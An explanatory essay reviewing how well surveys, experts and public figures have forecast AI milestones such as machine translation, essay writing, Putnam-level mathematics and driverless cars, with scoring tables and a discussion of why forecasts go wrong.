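A group's median date for a milestone is the year in which F(t), the average probability its members give to the milestone arriving by year t, reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of good machine translation by 2024 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's median date is 2024, even though one researcher is nearly certain and another thinks it unlikely. If a group judges the odds well, about half of its milestones should arrive after their median dates, so a single late one is weak evidence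 of bad forecasting.

### How the dates moved

Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 296 researchers similar questions in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked when someone would achieve a milestone and make it public, whereas Grace had asked when a leading laboratory would be able to achieve it within a year if it tried. Zhang's standard is stricter, but it is easier to check whether a milestone has met it. Grace repeated her questions in 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

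The table shows how the median dates changed. For the first four milestones, the 2016 and 2022 dates come from blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. He used the researchers' median answer instead of averaging their curves, so some of his 2016 dates differ from the published ones.

| Milestone | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | By 2033 |
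| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2029 (college essay) | 2025 | By 2033 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2032 | 2027 | By 2033 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2039 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 (easier definition) | 2060 | 2047 |

The 2023 dates for single milestones again come from averaged curves, which is probably why theorem proving seems to move eight years further away between 2022 and 2023. Larger changes are more meaningful, such as the Putnam date coming 24 years closer between 2016 and 2022. Translation was forecast to be seven years away in 2016 and still five years away in 2022.

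Zhang's team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. The sample is so small that the change could be due to chance, but it suggests that researchers in 2019 did not think a breakthrough was near.

That changed after ChatGPT came out. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year in the previous six. They were still cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no human input beyond the list of problems. Three years later, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and settle the Navier–Stokes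 problem, both Millennium Prize problems. People contributed to both proofs, so the milestone as worded has arguably not been met, but few people would now expect it to take until 2050.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers in 2023 what would have slowed AI most over the previous decade. On average, the researchers thought that AI would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and that halving progress in algorithms would have had one of the smallest effects. In more recent measurements, software improves faster than hardware, which suggests that the researchers underrated algorithms.

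### How good were the researchers?

At first, the 2016 group looked slightly too optimistic. Zhang's team calculated that the group's answers implied about four milestones by January 2022, but only two had arrived. About a year later, Alexander checked the same group's forecasts and found that six milestones had come earlier than its median dates and six had come later or were overdue. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside the range that the group was 90% sure of.

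Alexander was especially impressed that the survey respondents had picked 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a school essay, which matched his own judgment of when it could. But the published median from the same survey was 2026. Whether the group was exactly right or three years too late depends on how one combines the answers.

The 2022 group did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine of its milestones arrived early and none late, and eight of them came sooner than the researchers had thought at all likely. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

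Alexander also found almost no relationship between the order in which the researchers expected milestones and the order in which they came. The correlation was about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For example, the 2016 group expected truck driving 23 years before the Putnam milestone. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. At that time, driverless trucks still ran on only a few routes.

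### Individual forecasts and bets

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the set of rules that would reproduce a driver's behavior. They gave no date. They were right that nobody would write out all the rules, but Waymo's cars make such turns every day because neural networks learned from examples instead. Bar-Hillel had made much the same mistake about translation.

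Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He was counting cars that customers already owned, which a software update was supposed to turn into taxis. Tesla had no driverless taxis by the end of 2020, and in November 2026 it had a little over 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas.

Like Musk, many other executives made forecasts about self-driving cars that did not come true. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true by then (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

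Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo had a very similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024, which Brooks concedes was "8 years earlier than I predicted". But he argues that the technology the companies promised has not really arrived, because people still help the cars remotely.

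Brooks has a point about the promises, but he may overestimate how much help the cars need. He writes that people believe a remote worker steps in every few miles. Waymo's California figures imply about one stop with remote assistance every 200 miles, not counting advice given to moving cars.

Brooks also judges his forecasts inconsistently. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from summer 2026, he decided early that he had been right to predict that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. For that forecast, he agreed to count services with remote helpers. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 forecast, he would have to mark it wrong.

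The early verdict on the 50 cities is probably right, but it's less certain than he suggests. He assumed that Waymo would end 2026 in ten cities and would have to grow fivefold in a year to reach 50. Waymo was already in 15 metropolitan areas by late 2026, and some of these contain several of the 100 biggest cities. The Phoenix area, for example, includes Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicted in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the proceeds go to charity. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine has to fool at least two judges and rank at least as human as two of the three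 people.

This is much harder than the tests that LLMs have passed so far, the longest of which gave judges fifteen minutes. Kurzweil refused to claim an easy win in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. He published a conversation with it to show how poor it was. By October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered the question in Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. If he wins, it will be for a reason he didn't expect in 2002, when he thought that scientists would build such a machine by reverse-engineering the brain.

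### The scores

In this table, a median date counts as met if the milestone arrived by then, and a "no earlier than" forecast counts as missed if the milestone arrived before the stated date.

| Forecast | Reading of the milestone | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leon Dostert, 1954: computers translating in important fields within three to five years | Useful translations without human editing | Missed |
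| Vernor Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence by 2023 | Better than people at nearly all mental work | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1998: cheap computers as powerful as the brain in the 2020s | Moravec's own estimate of the brain's power | Met |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn | No date, and unclear whether learned skill counts | Too vague |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016: translation by 2024 | As good as a bilingual amateur on most written text in major languages | Met, about on time |
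| The same survey: school essays by 2026 | High grades for a history essay | Met, about three years early |
| The same survey: truck driving by 2027 | Better and cheaper than human drivers on ordinary freight routes | Not yet due, but likely to be late |
| The same survey: Putnam competition by 2050 | A score as high as the best student's | Met, about 25 years early |
| The same survey: publishable theorems by 2060 | Routinely, without human guidance | Not yet due |
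| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Nobody in the car to drive it, remote advice allowed | Missed |
| Brooks, 2018: no such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | The same | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Cars able to carry passengers without a driver | Missed |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019: cars that drive better than the median person by 2029 | Safer and more efficient in a wide range of conditions | Not yet due |
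| Translated, 2022: machine output as quick to correct as a colleague's work by 2027 | One second of editing per word | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2002: a machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | The two-hour interviews in the bet | Not yet due |

Some scores would change if the forecasts were read differently. If the translation forecast had meant matching professional translators, machines would have met it a little late for ordinary text, probably in 2025, and would not yet have met it for literature. If "driverless" excludes cars that receive remote advice, Brooks's forecast for 2032 has not been proved wrong.

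### Why forecasts go wrong

Vague milestones are hard to judge, even for forecasters who try to be strict. Brooks predicted that people would agree on the next big thing "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027, and he counts the prediction as fulfilled by LLMs. But LLMs are a form of deep learning (the use of large neural networks with many layers), as he says in the same post, so another judge could reasonably mark the prediction as still open.

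His habit of writing "no earlier than" also protects him from the error of predicting something too soon. Someone who says that flying cars won't be on sale before 2036 will be right even if they never go on sale. Such predictions are useful for countering hype, but they can't show that a forecaster knows when something will happen.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, people asked to name the year when machines could do every task gave a median answer 17 years away. For people asked to give probabilities for fixed years, the median was 34 years away. The two forms should lead to the same answer, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they average them. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference, moving the median date from 2047 to 2116.

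A survey's choice of answer categories can also mislead readers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked leading researchers when machines would become superintelligent. About two-thirds chose "more than 25 years". He combined them with those who chose "never" and described the whole group as considering superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. That group would have included someone who expected it in thirty years.

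Survey results also depend on who replies. In 2023, researchers in industry were only about 61% as likely to respond as researchers overall, although they knew the most about systems that companies had not yet released. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Yet the two groups differed by only a few months on truck driving, which suggests that people agree more when the task is concrete and the date is close.

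Driving forecasts have been wrong mostly because people mistook a demonstration for a product. After a successful test drive, a company still has to handle rare events, get permits, manage costs and expand city by city. Brooks argues that people wrongly assume new ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at the same speed. This seems right, and it helps explain why researchers have done better on translation, where a new model can reach millions of users as soon as it works.

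Finally, people may choose a date because it sounds reasonable. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Alexander describes a similar pattern, called Platt's law, in which forecasters always put advanced AI about thirty years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough off that the forecaster will probably have retired. Alexander found partial support for this pattern in the surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the milestone had stayed the same distance away, and not at all if the forecast had stayed the same.

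Later work has weakened the case against expert forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs and like earlier failures, but Grace's research group found an error in that comparison. The predicted wait has also shrunk sharply since 2022, falling from 38 years to 24 in a single year in the Grace surveys. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median Metaculus date for the first general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 (33 years away) to 2033 in June 2025 (eight years away). Forecasters who only wanted a safe-sounding number would not have moved that much, though they may have overreacted to ChatGPT.

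The forecast that machines will match people at translation, language understanding and driving within thirty years deserves some suspicion, because people tend to say "thirty years" when they don't know. It could still be right, and parts of it have already come true.

### Forecasts made in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the most detailed forecasts of 2026, made in April and May by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The panel predicted when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercially available AI system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human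 labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. One can turn the experts' figures into a rough probability for 2056, thirty years after the survey. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives 60% for 2056, and

0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

so the experts' answers imply about an even chance within thirty years. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

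The panel's forecast is for a much harder goal than translation alone. A machine would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, including translation, law and accounting. It could reach that standard in translation decades before it does in the last of the other occupations, so the panel's dates are a rough outer limit for translation and understanding text.

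The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its members predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that similar groups of experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

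Forecasters who expect faster progress have recently done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group that had been mostly accurate about benchmarks related to AI research. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every mental task by 2030, and 90% by 2040. But they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their success at predicting one year's benchmark scores is fairly weak evidence for their 2030 forecasts, because many of the hard cases in translation and conversation don't appear in benchmarks.

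*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds a similar split, with prediction markets and models based on computing trends centred on the 2030s and the large expert survey on 2047. Part of this gap is due to the survey's age, since the researchers answered it in autumn 2023 and might well give earlier dates now.

Forecasters have made far fewer careful predictions about driving. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general intelligence leaves out physical work, so even a confident forecast that it will arrive by 2035 doesn't imply that cars will drive themselves everywhere by then. Zhang's 2019 question about driving in a wide range of conditions comes closest to the claim, but its median date of 2029 is based on 18 people's answers. Brooks still doesn't expect a driverless taxi service to cover every street of Greenwich Village in New York,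 or of Cambridgeport in Massachusetts, before 2035. For the longer term, he thinks the number to watch is how often people have to help the cars, because it will determine whether the business makes money.
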